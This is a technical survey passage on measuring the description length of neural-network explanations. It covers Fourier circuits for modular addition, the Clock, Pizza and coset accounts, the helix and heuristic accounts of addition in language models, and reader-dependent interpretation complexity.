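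A decomposition can be a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component made up for each training input, chosen so that this component alone produces the right output. One further component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output but doesn't explain how the network works.

This decomposition would have a shorter description under the length measure. For a billion inputs, naming the one active component takes about 30 bits. Even if that component has rank one in each of the 24 matrices, the total is only 30 + 24α bits, compared with about 2,720 + 205α for the real decomposition.

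The requirement that unused parts can be removed in any combination excludes this decomposition, because on a given input, leaving in only some of the components for other inputs would change the output. The real decomposition meets the requirement only partly. When an optimiser searched for the most harmful removals, the difference between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, on a scale where zero means identical predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an optimiser can also exploit harmless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

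Counting the dictionary toward the explanation's length would exclude the lookup table without any such test. Each new input would add a component with at least 1,536 numbers, or about 49,000 bits at 32 bits each, and save only a 16-bit table entry.

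## Fourier components and other mathematical functions as primitives

A learned dictionary takes many bits to define because the definition has to list every number in it. A mathematical function such as the cosine takes far fewer, since a short program can calculate it and the same program works for every network. In descriptions of networks that do arithmetic, a few such functions can replace long lists of weights and activations. But researchers have described similar networks with different functions, and a function that shortens one description can lengthen another.

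### Waves on the residues

The residues modulo *p* are the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1. A function on them is a list of *p* values, one for each residue. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this list as a sum of waves. If *p* is odd, every real-valued function *f* has exactly one set of coefficients for which

*f*(*x*) = *C* + Σ [*A*ₖ cos(2π*kx*/*p*) + *B*ₖ sin(2π*kx*/*p*)],

where the sum runs over *k* from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2. The number *k* is the frequency, meaning how many full waves fit between 0 and *p*. Higher frequencies add nothing, because on whole numbers the cosine with frequency *p* − *k* has the same values as the cosine with frequency *k*, and the sine only changes sign.

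For *p* = 113, the Fourier transform turns 113 numbers into 113 coefficients, two for each of the 56 frequencies plus the constant *C*. It shortens a description only if most of the coefficients are zero or small enough to leave out.

### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues applied this transform to the weights of their modular-addition network. In the matrix that converts the input numbers into activations, only six of the 56 frequencies had any noticeable size. The rest of the network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, the algorithm runs as follows:

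1. For each of the five frequencies, the network represents *a* by cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), and *b* in the same way. The two values give a point on a circle at the angle *w*ₖ*a*.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine the points for *a* and *b* through the identities cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*). The result is the point at the sum of the two angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so starting again at 0 after 112 needs no separate step.
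3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*))cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*))sin(*w*ₖ*c*). The terms that contain only *c* are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its weights.
4. The network adds up the five cosines, each multiplied by its own strength αₖ, to get the score of *c*.

When *c* is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. For other candidates they partly cancel. If the five strengths are equal, the right answer scores 5, and the two best wrong candidates, 16 places away on either side, score 2.59. The immediate neighbours of the right answer score −1.97. A single frequency would also rank the right answer first, but it would score 1 and two wrong candidates would score 0.998, so a tiny error could reverse the order.

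The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The main evidence that the network uses the five frequencies comes from Nanda and colleagues' interventions on it. Removing any one of the frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

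### The length of the Fourier description

There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five of 56 frequencies, so naming the five takes log₂(3,819,816), or about 22 bits. At eight bits each, the strengths take another 40. The instruction to pick the *c* with the highest value of

Σ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

has around 20 symbols, or 100 bits at five bits each, and the number 113 adds seven. The total is about 170 bits.

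In the same code, "*a* + *b* mod 113" takes less than 30 bits. An explanation that only has to predict the answers doesn't need to specify the frequencies and strengths, since any choice of frequencies with positive strengths ranks the right answer first. They are worth including only when the explanation has to match the network's scores or its internal steps.

The answers need no corrections. The formula depends only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so if it is right for one pair, it is right for all. The network makes no mistakes either. Its average loss on the roughly 8,940 withheld pairs is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and a single wrong answer would raise the average to at least 7.7 × 10⁻⁵.

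The network's 113³ scores, about 1.44 million, take 11.5 million bits at eight bits each. The formula leaves 5% of their variation unexplained, so correcting its prediction of a score takes roughly 2.2 bits fewer than sending the score from scratch. This saves about 3.1 million bits and leaves 8.4 million. Most of this remainder may not be worth describing, because the loss falls to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ when the formula's scores replace the network's. But an explanation meant to reproduce the scores exactly has to include it.

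The hidden layer falls between the two. For 433 of its 512 units, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation. Such a polynomial has at most 13 independent coefficients, and two more numbers give the unit's effect on the scores. At eight bits per number, the 433 units take about 53,000 bits. The other 79 units have no such formula, and listing the 256 weights of each takes another 162,000 bits.

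| What the explanation covers | Fourier description, in bits | Plain list, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for all pairs | 170 | 87,000 |
| Hidden layer, approximately | 215,000 | 1.05 million |
| Scores for all pairs | 8.4 million | 11.5 million |

Replacing the 433 units with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy, so the polynomials describe the hidden layer well. This description is about a fifth as long as the list of weights at the same precision, but two and a half times as long as the lookup table of answers, even before counting any corrections to the polynomials.

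Some of the compression in such descriptions doesn't depend on Fourier functions. The matrix that leads from the hidden units to the scores has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. Nanda and colleagues approximate it using weighted sums of ten columns, one sine and one cosine for each frequency, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm. A formula generates the columns, so only the 5,120 weights remain to be listed. A language without sines and cosines could list the same ten columns using 1,130 more numbers, so most of the compression comes from the matrix having only ten important directions.

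### Functions that are short in only one basis

A basis is a set of functions whose multiples can be added to build any other function. The waves are one basis for functions on the residues. The ordinary list of values uses another basis, in which each function is 1 at a single residue and 0 elsewhere. When *p* is prime, the uncertainty principle implies that no nonzero function has a short description in both bases.

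The mathematician Tao, in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order*, proves that for every function *f* that is not zero everywhere,

(number of nonzero values of *f*) + (number of nonzero Fourier coefficients of *f*) ≥ *p* + 1.

He uses the complex form of the transform, in which a cosine with frequency *k* has two coefficients, one for *k* and one for *p* − *k*. For *p* = 113, the sum is at least 114. The bit counts in the following table include eight bits per number, plus the bits needed to name a residue or a frequency.

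| Function | Nonzero values | Nonzero coefficients | Bits as values | Bits as waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at one residue, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 113 | 15 | 904 |
| A cosine with one frequency | 113 | 2 | 904 | 22 |

The proof uses a theorem that Chebotarëv proved in 1926. The values of the complex waves form a *p* × *p* matrix, with a row for each residue and a column for each frequency. Chebotarëv showed that if *p* is prime, any *n* rows and *n* columns of this matrix form a smaller matrix whose determinant is not zero. Suppose that *f* is nonzero at *n* residues and that *n* of its coefficients are zero. This gives *n* linear equations for the *n* nonzero values. Because the determinant is not zero, the equations hold only if all of these values are zero, which contradicts the assumption. At most *n* − 1 coefficients can therefore be zero, so at least *p* − *n* + 1 are not.

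Tao calls the two bases "totally skew". He also proves the converse, that for any set of residues and any set of frequencies whose sizes add up to at least *p* + 1, some function is nonzero at exactly those residues and has exactly those frequencies. So every trade-off between the extremes in the table is possible, with fewer terms in one basis and more in the other.

For composite moduli, only a weaker rule holds in general: the number of nonzero values times the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients is at least the modulus. Modulo 64, the function that is 1 at the multiples of 8 and 0 elsewhere has eight of each, so it is short in both bases. Changing the modulus to 67, which is prime, rules out such functions.

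The principle also limits what the modular-addition network can do with five frequencies. The ideal function, which scores the right answer 1 and every other candidate 0, needs all 113 coefficients. Five frequencies give only ten, so the scores must be nonzero for at least 104 of the 113 candidates. The network can still answer correctly because its answer is the candidate with the highest score.

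The addition table itself is also no shorter in the Fourier basis. For a fixed answer *c*, 113 of the 12,769 pairs satisfy *a* + *b* = *c* (mod 113). The function that marks these pairs also has exactly 113 nonzero coefficients when it is Fourier transformed in both inputs. The waves give a short description of the particular smooth scores that this network learned, which a different network might not share.

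The Fourier pattern in a network depends on the operation it was trained on. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that a few frequencies often dominate in networks trained on modular addition, while networks trained on modular multiplication typically show a bias toward either sines or cosines. They therefore needed a different measure of progress for each operation.

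A different basis may work better for multiplication. Modulo 113, every nonzero residue is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents modulo 112. A network could therefore use waves in the exponent to multiply, just as it can use ordinary waves to add. But a single complex wave in the exponent has 112 nonzero coefficients in the ordinary Fourier basis. A researcher who looks only for sparse ordinary frequencies could miss a network that uses one such wave, and might conclude that the network has no simple structure.

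### Defining the transform once

A language that accepts only lists of values, or only lists of coefficients, cannot avoid the uncertainty principle. A universal language can define the transform once and then use whichever basis gives the shorter description. Suppose the definition takes 500 bits, including a program for the cosine. A single cosine modulo 113 then takes 522 bits instead of 904, so the definition saves bits even if it is used only once. The Fourier description of the network's answers grows from 170 to 670 bits, which is still far shorter than the 87,000-bit table.

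The definition matters more when the modulus is small. Modulo 13, a list of values takes 104 bits and a cosine takes about 19, so each cosine saves only about 85 bits. A description must contain six cosines before the total saving exceeds the 500 bits needed for the definition.

The definition of the cosine can also be approximate. A zigzag of straight lines between 1 and −1 never differs from the cosine by more than about 0.21. If the zigzag replaces the cosine in a sum of five components of equal strength, the right answer still scores 5, and no wrong candidate can score more than 3.65. A description therefore needs a precise cosine only if it must give the scores as well as the answers.

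A universal language needs few bits to describe the function that is 1 at a single residue and 0 elsewhere, even through its Fourier coefficients. All 113 coefficients have the same size and their phases follow a regular pattern, so one formula generates them. The uncertainty principle limits how few coefficients can be nonzero, but many nonzero coefficients can still have a short description if they follow a rule.

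Once the language includes the definition, however, description length provides little evidence about which basis a network uses, because any description in one basis can be translated into the other with at most a few hundred extra bits. Only evidence from inside the network, such as the effect of removing single frequencies, can distinguish between the two bases.

### Clock, Pizza and remainders

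The Clock and Pizza procedures use the same waves but combine them differently. For one frequency, Zhong and colleagues give the scores as

Clock: cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in Pizza is the averaged point's distance from the centre of the circle. It is close to zero when *a* and *b* lie on nearly opposite sides, because their average then falls near the centre, where the slices meet. A small factor wouldn't change the answer in exact arithmetic, since multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. But it matters a great deal in the trained network, and the accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network fell to 32.8% with only one circle left in place. The full network uses several circles, so pairs on opposite sides of one circle can lie close together on another.

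Both formulas select the same answers, so a comparison based on the answers alone always favours Clock, which is slightly shorter. If the explanation must also match the scores, the comparison clearly favours Pizza for this network. The Pizza factor takes about nine symbols, or 45 bits. For a single isolated circle, it raises the explained variation from about 75% to 99%, which shortens the corrections by roughly 2.5 bits for each of the 59³ = 205,379 scores, or half a million bits in total. No plausible change of language would reverse a difference of that size.

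*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a 2024 finding by Yip and colleagues that the hidden layer of Pizza networks performs numerical integration, which turns a wave in (*a* + *b*)/2 into a wave in *a* + *b*. Each unit contributes one term of a sum that approximates an integral. A formula for the integral has the same length however many units the layer has, whereas the polynomials above take about 120 more bits for each unit. But the formula leaves out how each unit differs from its ideal term, and those differences would have to go into the corrections.

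*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a single description for both Clock and Pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation modulo *n* into smaller ones when *n* is a product of numbers with no common factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only residue modulo 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The residues that share a remainder on division by one of these factors form a coset, so 10 is where the two cosets intersect.

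A wave can detect cosets. For example, the cosine with frequency 11 modulo 66 repeats every six steps, so its value depends only on the remainder on division by 6. Modulo the prime 67, no wave has exact cosets, but the cosine with frequency 11 still has similar values at residues six apart, such as 0, 6 and 12. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such residues an approximate coset. In their account, each hidden unit is active on one approximate coset or a combination of several, and the output weights select the answer that the active units have in common.

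They also ask how many frequencies are enough. Let *m* be the number of frequencies, drawn at random and given equal strength. The right answer beats every other candidate by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For *n* = 113 and *m* = 5, this guarantees a lead of about 0.87 with probability one half. The guarantee is conservative, since Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies have a lead of 2.41 at equal strengths. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so the number of bits needed to name them grows with the square of that logarithm, while the lookup table grows faster than *n*². In trained networks of several types, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with *n*.

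The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs learned all of the roughly *n*/2 frequencies. Adding a second layer or a trainable representation reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The Fourier basis suits both kinds of network equally well, but listing the strengths of the frequencies takes 56 numbers for the first kind and about five for the second.

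This account covers more networks than Clock or Pizza, but it is less specific about each of them. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use exact cosets wherever the modulus allows them. They then found many units with frequencies that don't divide the modulus and saw no meaningful difference between these and the others, so they widened the definition. The wider definition allows runs of any length, including the complete set of residues. A description therefore has to specify where each run ends and how strongly the unit responds along it, which is much the same information as the wave's frequency and phase. The new account is best read as describing what the networks have in common, and a description of a particular network still needs the formula for its scores.

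### Representations and cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them in which every element has an inverse. The ways to reorder a row of objects also form a group. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so a table of the results of combining every pair has 14,400 entries, or about 99,500 bits. The result can depend on which reordering comes first, so ordinary sine and cosine waves are not enough to describe this table.

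Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, call Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". They generalise the algorithm using representations, which assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by *w*ₖ*a*, whose entries are sines and cosines. For other groups, the network can in principle multiply the matrices of *a* and *b* and compare the product with the matrix of each candidate *c*.

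Stander and colleagues (2024) disagreed, as McCracken and colleagues report. They studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead. One coset is the set of all reorderings that move the first object to the third position. If one reordering moves the first object to the second position, and the next moves whatever is in the second position to the third, their combination belongs to this coset. The network can get the answer by working out where each object ends up.

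The two languages are closely related. One representation of the reorderings of five objects uses 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones, in which a 1 marks which object moves to which position. Each of the 25 entries is 1 on exactly one coset of the kind just described and 0 elsewhere. A short definition is therefore enough to translate between this representation and cosets, so an explanation that uses one can't be much shorter than an explanation that uses the other. Other representations don't reduce to cosets as directly, and the two accounts can still predict different values inside a network.

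Compact proofs are one way to compare the two accounts, because a proof based on the more accurate account should guarantee a higher accuracy for the same amount of checking. This test doesn't depend on whether researchers find matrices or cosets simpler.

McCracken and colleagues take the coset result as support for their account, since every exact coset is also an approximate one. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Their evidence so far comes from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' work on reorderings, and they have not tested the many other groups.

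### Two accounts of addition in language models

Unlike the small networks above, which learned only one operation, language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Two research groups have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how these models add.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In their account, each important hidden unit responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. A unit might respond when the result lies between 150 and 180, when the first number is even, or when a number ends in 2. Enough of these small contributions together usually favour the right answer.

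Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a version of Clock. They describe the model's representation of a number *a* with nine functions: *a* itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The function *a* gives a straight line and each sine-cosine pair gives a circle, which together form a generalised helix. Attention heads move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the text, several hidden layers combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers convert that helix into the scores for the answer.

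| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Most detailed analysis | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Problems | Four operations, numbers up to 300 | Mainly addition, numbers up to 99 |
| Main test | Removing units | Replacing activations with fitted formulas |

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark did their most detailed work on GPT-J, but Nikankin and colleagues did theirs on Llama3-8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't study.

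Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 hidden units per layer, in 16 layers of Llama3-8B, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these 3,200 units to at least one heuristic, requiring at least 60% overlap between the problems that most strongly activated a unit and those the heuristic predicts would activate it. Removing all the units matched to one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. When they removed 25 units per layer from Pythia-6.9B, chosen to match a given problem, accuracy fell almost to zero.

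Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the helix contains the information the model uses. They ran GPT-J on one addition problem, replaced its activations for the first number with those for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. They then repeated this with fitted approximations in place of the real activations. All the approximations in the table have nine dimensions. The learned directions are the nine along which the activations vary most, and the polynomial uses *a*, *a*², …, *a*⁹.

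| Task | Real activations | Learned directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activations, while a polynomial of the same size recovers only 37%. This is good evidence for the periodic functions, especially since a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. But for division the helix is no better than the polynomial, and for multiplication it is only slightly better. The learned directions do better than both on these two tasks. The representation of a number therefore contains structure that the helix leaves out, and how much this matters depends on the task.

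We can't decide between the two accounts by comparing answers. For numbers up to 99, the lookup table has 10,000 entries with 199 possible sums, so it takes about 76,000 bits. GPT-J answers 80.5% of these problems correctly, which leaves 1,950 exceptions to the rule "*a* + *b*". The rule and its exceptions take about 41,000 bits if each exception has its own address. That is shorter than the table whichever mechanism produces the answers.

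Which account of the mechanism is shorter depends on the level of description. At the level of representations, the helix needs only four periods and a few formulas, while the heuristics have no equally short summary. At the level of single units, the heuristics are shorter. Based on the number of options that Nikankin and colleagues allow, a heuristic takes between 10 and 14 bits to specify, plus perhaps eight for its strength, so all 3,200 units would take about 64,000 bits. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit each of GPT-J's 4,587 most important units with 27 numbers, which takes about 990,000 bits at eight bits per number. Neither figure includes the many corrections that both descriptions would need. The fitted formulas preserve roughly 75% of the performance obtained with the units' real values.

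Whether a "bag of heuristics" looks like a compact general method or almost like memorisation also depends on the range of problems. For addition with numbers up to 300, the table has 90,601 entries and takes about 836,000 bits, 13 times as many as the heuristics. For numbers up to 99, the table takes 76,000 bits, and the heuristics would be only slightly shorter if the model needed the same ones.

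Much of the evidence fits both accounts. A unit that responds to even sums also follows a wave with period 2, and a unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be responding to part of a wave with period 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role and argue only that these are part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that Clock may be one method among several. Removing units can't distinguish the two accounts, because under both, the model should fail without the units that carry these patterns.

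The helix and heuristic accounts conflict over whether the patterns form one coordinated calculation. If they do, the hidden layers must combine the helices for *a* and *b* according to the trigonometric identities. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for *a* + *b* appears, but they couldn't isolate the step that produces it. The heuristics also include remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13, which don't match any of the helix's periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. If units with these patterns contribute much to addition in GPT-J, the helix doesn't fully explain how the model adds.

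One could test this by describing the same GPT-J units in both ways, on the same problems, and comparing how well the model performs when each description replaces the real activations. The result might not apply to other models. Both groups point out that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time may add differently, because it has to combine the digits first.

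## Human-readable concepts as primitives

Researchers can test a helix or a list of heuristics by substituting it for a network's real activations, but they write both descriptions for people to read. A reader who learned arithmetic at school needs no definition of "even" or "remainder", so an explanation for this reader can use both words as primitives. This suggests measuring an explanation's length in concepts that its reader already has.

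Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the reader, because readers start with different concepts and expectations and want to do different things with the explanation. Someone who has to guarantee that a safety-critical system works needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor or steer it. The first difference directly affects length, since Bushnaq's 17th-century scholar needs an account of combustion that a modern mechanic can skip. A length measured this way therefore depends on the reader as well as the network.

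### Turning a sentence into bits

The simplest measure of an explanation's length is the number of words. If each of 50,257 possible words (the size of GPT-2's vocabulary) has a code of the same length, a word takes log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits. "Add the two numbers" then takes about 62 bits.

A language model provides a finer measure. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an ideal code gives a word with probability *p* a length of −log₂(*p*) bits. Suppose the model assigns 1/1,000 to "add", 1/4 to "the", 1/16 to "two" and 1/2 to "numbers". The four words take about 10, 2, 4 and 1 bits, so the sentence takes about 17 bits.

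Under this code, only probable texts have short descriptions, and there can be only a few of them because the probabilities of all texts add up to at most 1. As with any description language, the language model must be chosen before anyone sees the table, and it is easy to break this rule without noticing. For example, a model trained on papers about modular addition will probably assign a higher probability to "the network uses a few Fourier frequencies" than an older model would, which makes the explanation shorter even though the network is the same.

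A probable sentence takes few bits to encode but may say very little. For example, nobody could work out any of the network's answers from "The network has learned the pattern." Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations detailed enough to run, like pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a working program. Only a reader can run an English sentence, by acting as its interpreter.

### What the reader supplies

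Nobody can write down everything a person knows about English and arithmetic. Even if a language model the size of GPT-2 could stand in for the reader, its weights would be more than 45,000 times as long as the lookup table for addition modulo 113, so the margin rule would not guarantee anything.

It is more useful to translate only the knowledge that the sentence draws on. "Add the two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" has 12 words, or about 187 bits at 15.6 bits each. A circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates can do the same with numbers written as seven binary digits:

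1. Add *a* and *b* digit by digit, with carries. This takes 32 gates and gives a sum *s* of at most 224.
2. Add 15 to *s*, which takes 13 gates. The result is 128 or more exactly when *s* is at least 113, and its last seven digits are then *s* − 113.
3. Output those seven digits if the result is 128 or more, and the last seven digits of *s* otherwise. This takes 21 gates.

Each gate takes 18 bits: seven to name each of its two sources, one per source to mark whether it is negated, and two to choose the operation. The 66 gates therefore take 1,188 bits. Relying on the reader's knowledge of arithmetic saves about 1,000 bits, which is small compared with the table's 87,000.

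The reader's prior knowledge matters more for single-digit addition. "Add the two numbers" is 363 bits shorter than the 425-bit lookup table. A circuit for the same task has 17 gates at 14 bits each, or 238 bits, which is 187 bits shorter than the table. Nearly half of the first saving came from the reader already knowing how to add.

Features without an English name need long descriptions. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" in texts about rivers, on "run" in texts about stockings, and on closing brackets in football results. English has no word for this combination, so it has to be paraphrased. A 30-word paraphrase takes about 468 bits, while a feature for dogs takes one word, or about 16 bits. This difference reflects the vocabulary of English, and the network may compute both features equally easily.

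Researchers can name such a feature, define the name once and then use it as a single word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a companion paper in which Ayonrinde proposes teaching people the concepts that machines use. Later explanations would be shorter for people who had learned these concepts.

For many features, correcting a description's errors takes far more bits than the description itself. In a common method, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active at 10,000 of a million positions in a text. Listing these positions takes about 80,800 bits. If the description also selects 10,000 positions and 7,000 of them are right, correcting the 3,000 false positives and 3,000 omissions takes about 38,200 bits. The description then saves about 42,600 bits, minus its own length.

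Correcting an omission takes roughly ten bits in this example, so a paraphrase that is 450 bits longer still reduces the total length if it finds about 50 more of the active positions. The number of corrections also depends on who applies the description. For instance, two readers may disagree about which sentences "express doubt", and each would then need a different list of corrections.

### Separating the network from the reader

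Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into a term that depends on the network and a term that depends on the reader. They describe a network as a wiring diagram *D* connecting parts that each compute a function. An explanation describes every part in human terms, and each description has to agree with what the part computes.

The description must also be detailed enough to reconstruct the part's function within a chosen tolerance. This rules out labels like "a mathematical function", which are true of every part. Gauderis and colleagues add that reconstructing all the parts recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is guaranteed only when the tolerance is zero, because small errors can grow as they pass from one part to the next.

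The first term, *representation complexity*, is the length of the wiring diagram plus the lengths of the parts' functions:

L_rep = L(*D*) + Σ L(*f*), summed over the parts *f*.

The second term, *interpretation complexity* or L_int, is the length of a rule that translates these functions into the reader's terms. It grows with the distance between what the parts compute and the concepts the reader knows. Gauderis and colleagues prove that

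L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int.

The proof resembles that of the invariance theorem. The wiring and the parts determine the network's function, and the translation rule turns this function into the explanation. Anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the rule can therefore produce the explanation, so its shortest description needs no more bits than all of these together. (In a universal language, joining the separate descriptions takes a few more bits, which the inequality leaves out.)

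Suppose someone now finds another decomposition that computes the same function and has a lower representation complexity. The sum of the two terms falls or stays the same if and only if

decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int.

Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. They illustrate representation complexity with a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and outputs scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight uses eight bits, and each box or wire in the diagram uses 16.

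| Decomposition | Wiring, in bits | Weights, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour scores share a first step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour scores have separate paths | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The version with separate paths is 352 bits shorter than the single matrix. By the criterion, it gives a shorter explanation only if interpreting its three parts takes at most 352 more bits than interpreting the single matrix. At 16 bits per word, that is 22 words, which is enough for a few short labels but not for long paraphrases of three unnamed features.

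Gauderis and colleagues say that the constants matter less than the direction of the inequality. Separating the paths shortens the second decomposition however many bits each element takes, because it removes both weights and a wire. But the comparison with the single matrix depends on the constants. If a box or wire took 75 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would have the shortest description of the three.

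The criterion also compares only upper limits on the length of an explanation. Lowering the upper limit doesn't guarantee that the shortest explanation is any shorter. If two decompositions compute exactly the same function, and the same rule translates that function into human terms, they produce the same explanation, so its shortest possible length is the same for both. A better decomposition gives a shorter way of deriving the explanation, which is valuable in practice because nobody can calculate the shortest one.

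### Do shorter codes favour what people find easier?

Applying the criterion requires a value for interpretation complexity, which nobody knows how to measure well. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by choosing the code for the network so that it favours whatever people are likely to understand, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structures. They call the code comonotonic if, for any two decompositions M and M′,

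L_rep(M′) ≤ L_rep(M) implies L_int(M′) ≤ L_int(M).

With such a code, a shorter decomposition is never harder to interpret, so every compression meets the criterion. This follows almost immediately from the assumption. But checking the assumption requires measuring which decompositions people find easier to interpret, and the code was meant to replace that measurement. Gauderis and colleagues point out that the code in the classifier example doesn't satisfy the assumption.

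They also give an example of how it can fail. A compression may replace parts that correspond to human concepts in a simple, linear way with parts that correspond to them only through a complicated function. This shortens the network's description but makes the translation into human concepts longer.

A code also can't be comonotonic for two readers if one finds M easier than M′ and the other finds M′ easier. Whichever decomposition gets the shorter length, one reader finds it harder, and equal lengths would be correct only if both readers found the two equally easy. A single code can therefore work only for readers who rank all the decompositions in the same order.

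The criterion itself requires less, because it allows interpretation to become harder as long as the network's description shrinks by at least as many bits as the difficulty grows. A compression that shortens the description by 100,000 bits can meet the criterion even if its parts need several pages of explanation, so a rough estimate of the reader's difficulty may be enough when the reduction is large.

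The choice of a comonotonic code depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which affect their computation but which nobody can translate into human terms.

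Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the conjecture is true, and they leave the definitions of the complexity class and of "most" to later work. They state it because, in their view, mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without some version of it. That makes it a reasonable working assumption but isn't evidence that it's true.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't give Gauderis and colleagues the comonotonic code they want, because that code requires a ranking by difficulty and the conjecture is only that understanding is possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to the universality of computers: just as one universal machine can simulate another, people could understand an equally capable intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. But the interpreter that lets one machine simulate another can be extremely long. Similarly, people might be able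 to understand every concept a network uses but need extremely long explanations for some of them.

Gauderis and colleagues reply that their formal results don't assume optimism. They argue that if the parts of a network have no simpler interpretation, compression with a comonotonic code will fail, and the failure will reveal this. That is correct for an ideal search with a code known to be comonotonic. In practice, a search can also fail because it missed a good decomposition, and with the wrong code it can succeed but return parts that nobody understands. They also cite practical evidence that compression often produces interpretable parts. This evidence supports using compression as a guide, but it doesn't guarantee that compressing any particular network will produce interpretable parts.

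### Which primitives people use

Psychologists have measured which rules people find easy to learn, though for much simpler objects than networks. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) compared how hard a concept is to learn with the length of its shortest logical formula. Feldman counted length in literals, so "*a* and not *b*" has a length of two.

The 215 participants learned to recognise species of "amoebas" that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. Feldman tested 41 types of concept, each with three or four features and two to four positive examples. Participants saw all the members and non-members of a species for five seconds per positive example, then classified every amoeba from memory. For most types, he also tested a version with the members and non-members swapped.

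Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Feldman's measure of formula length can't explain this preference, because a concept and its opposite have formulas of the same length. Formula length and this preference together explained about half of the variation in performance.

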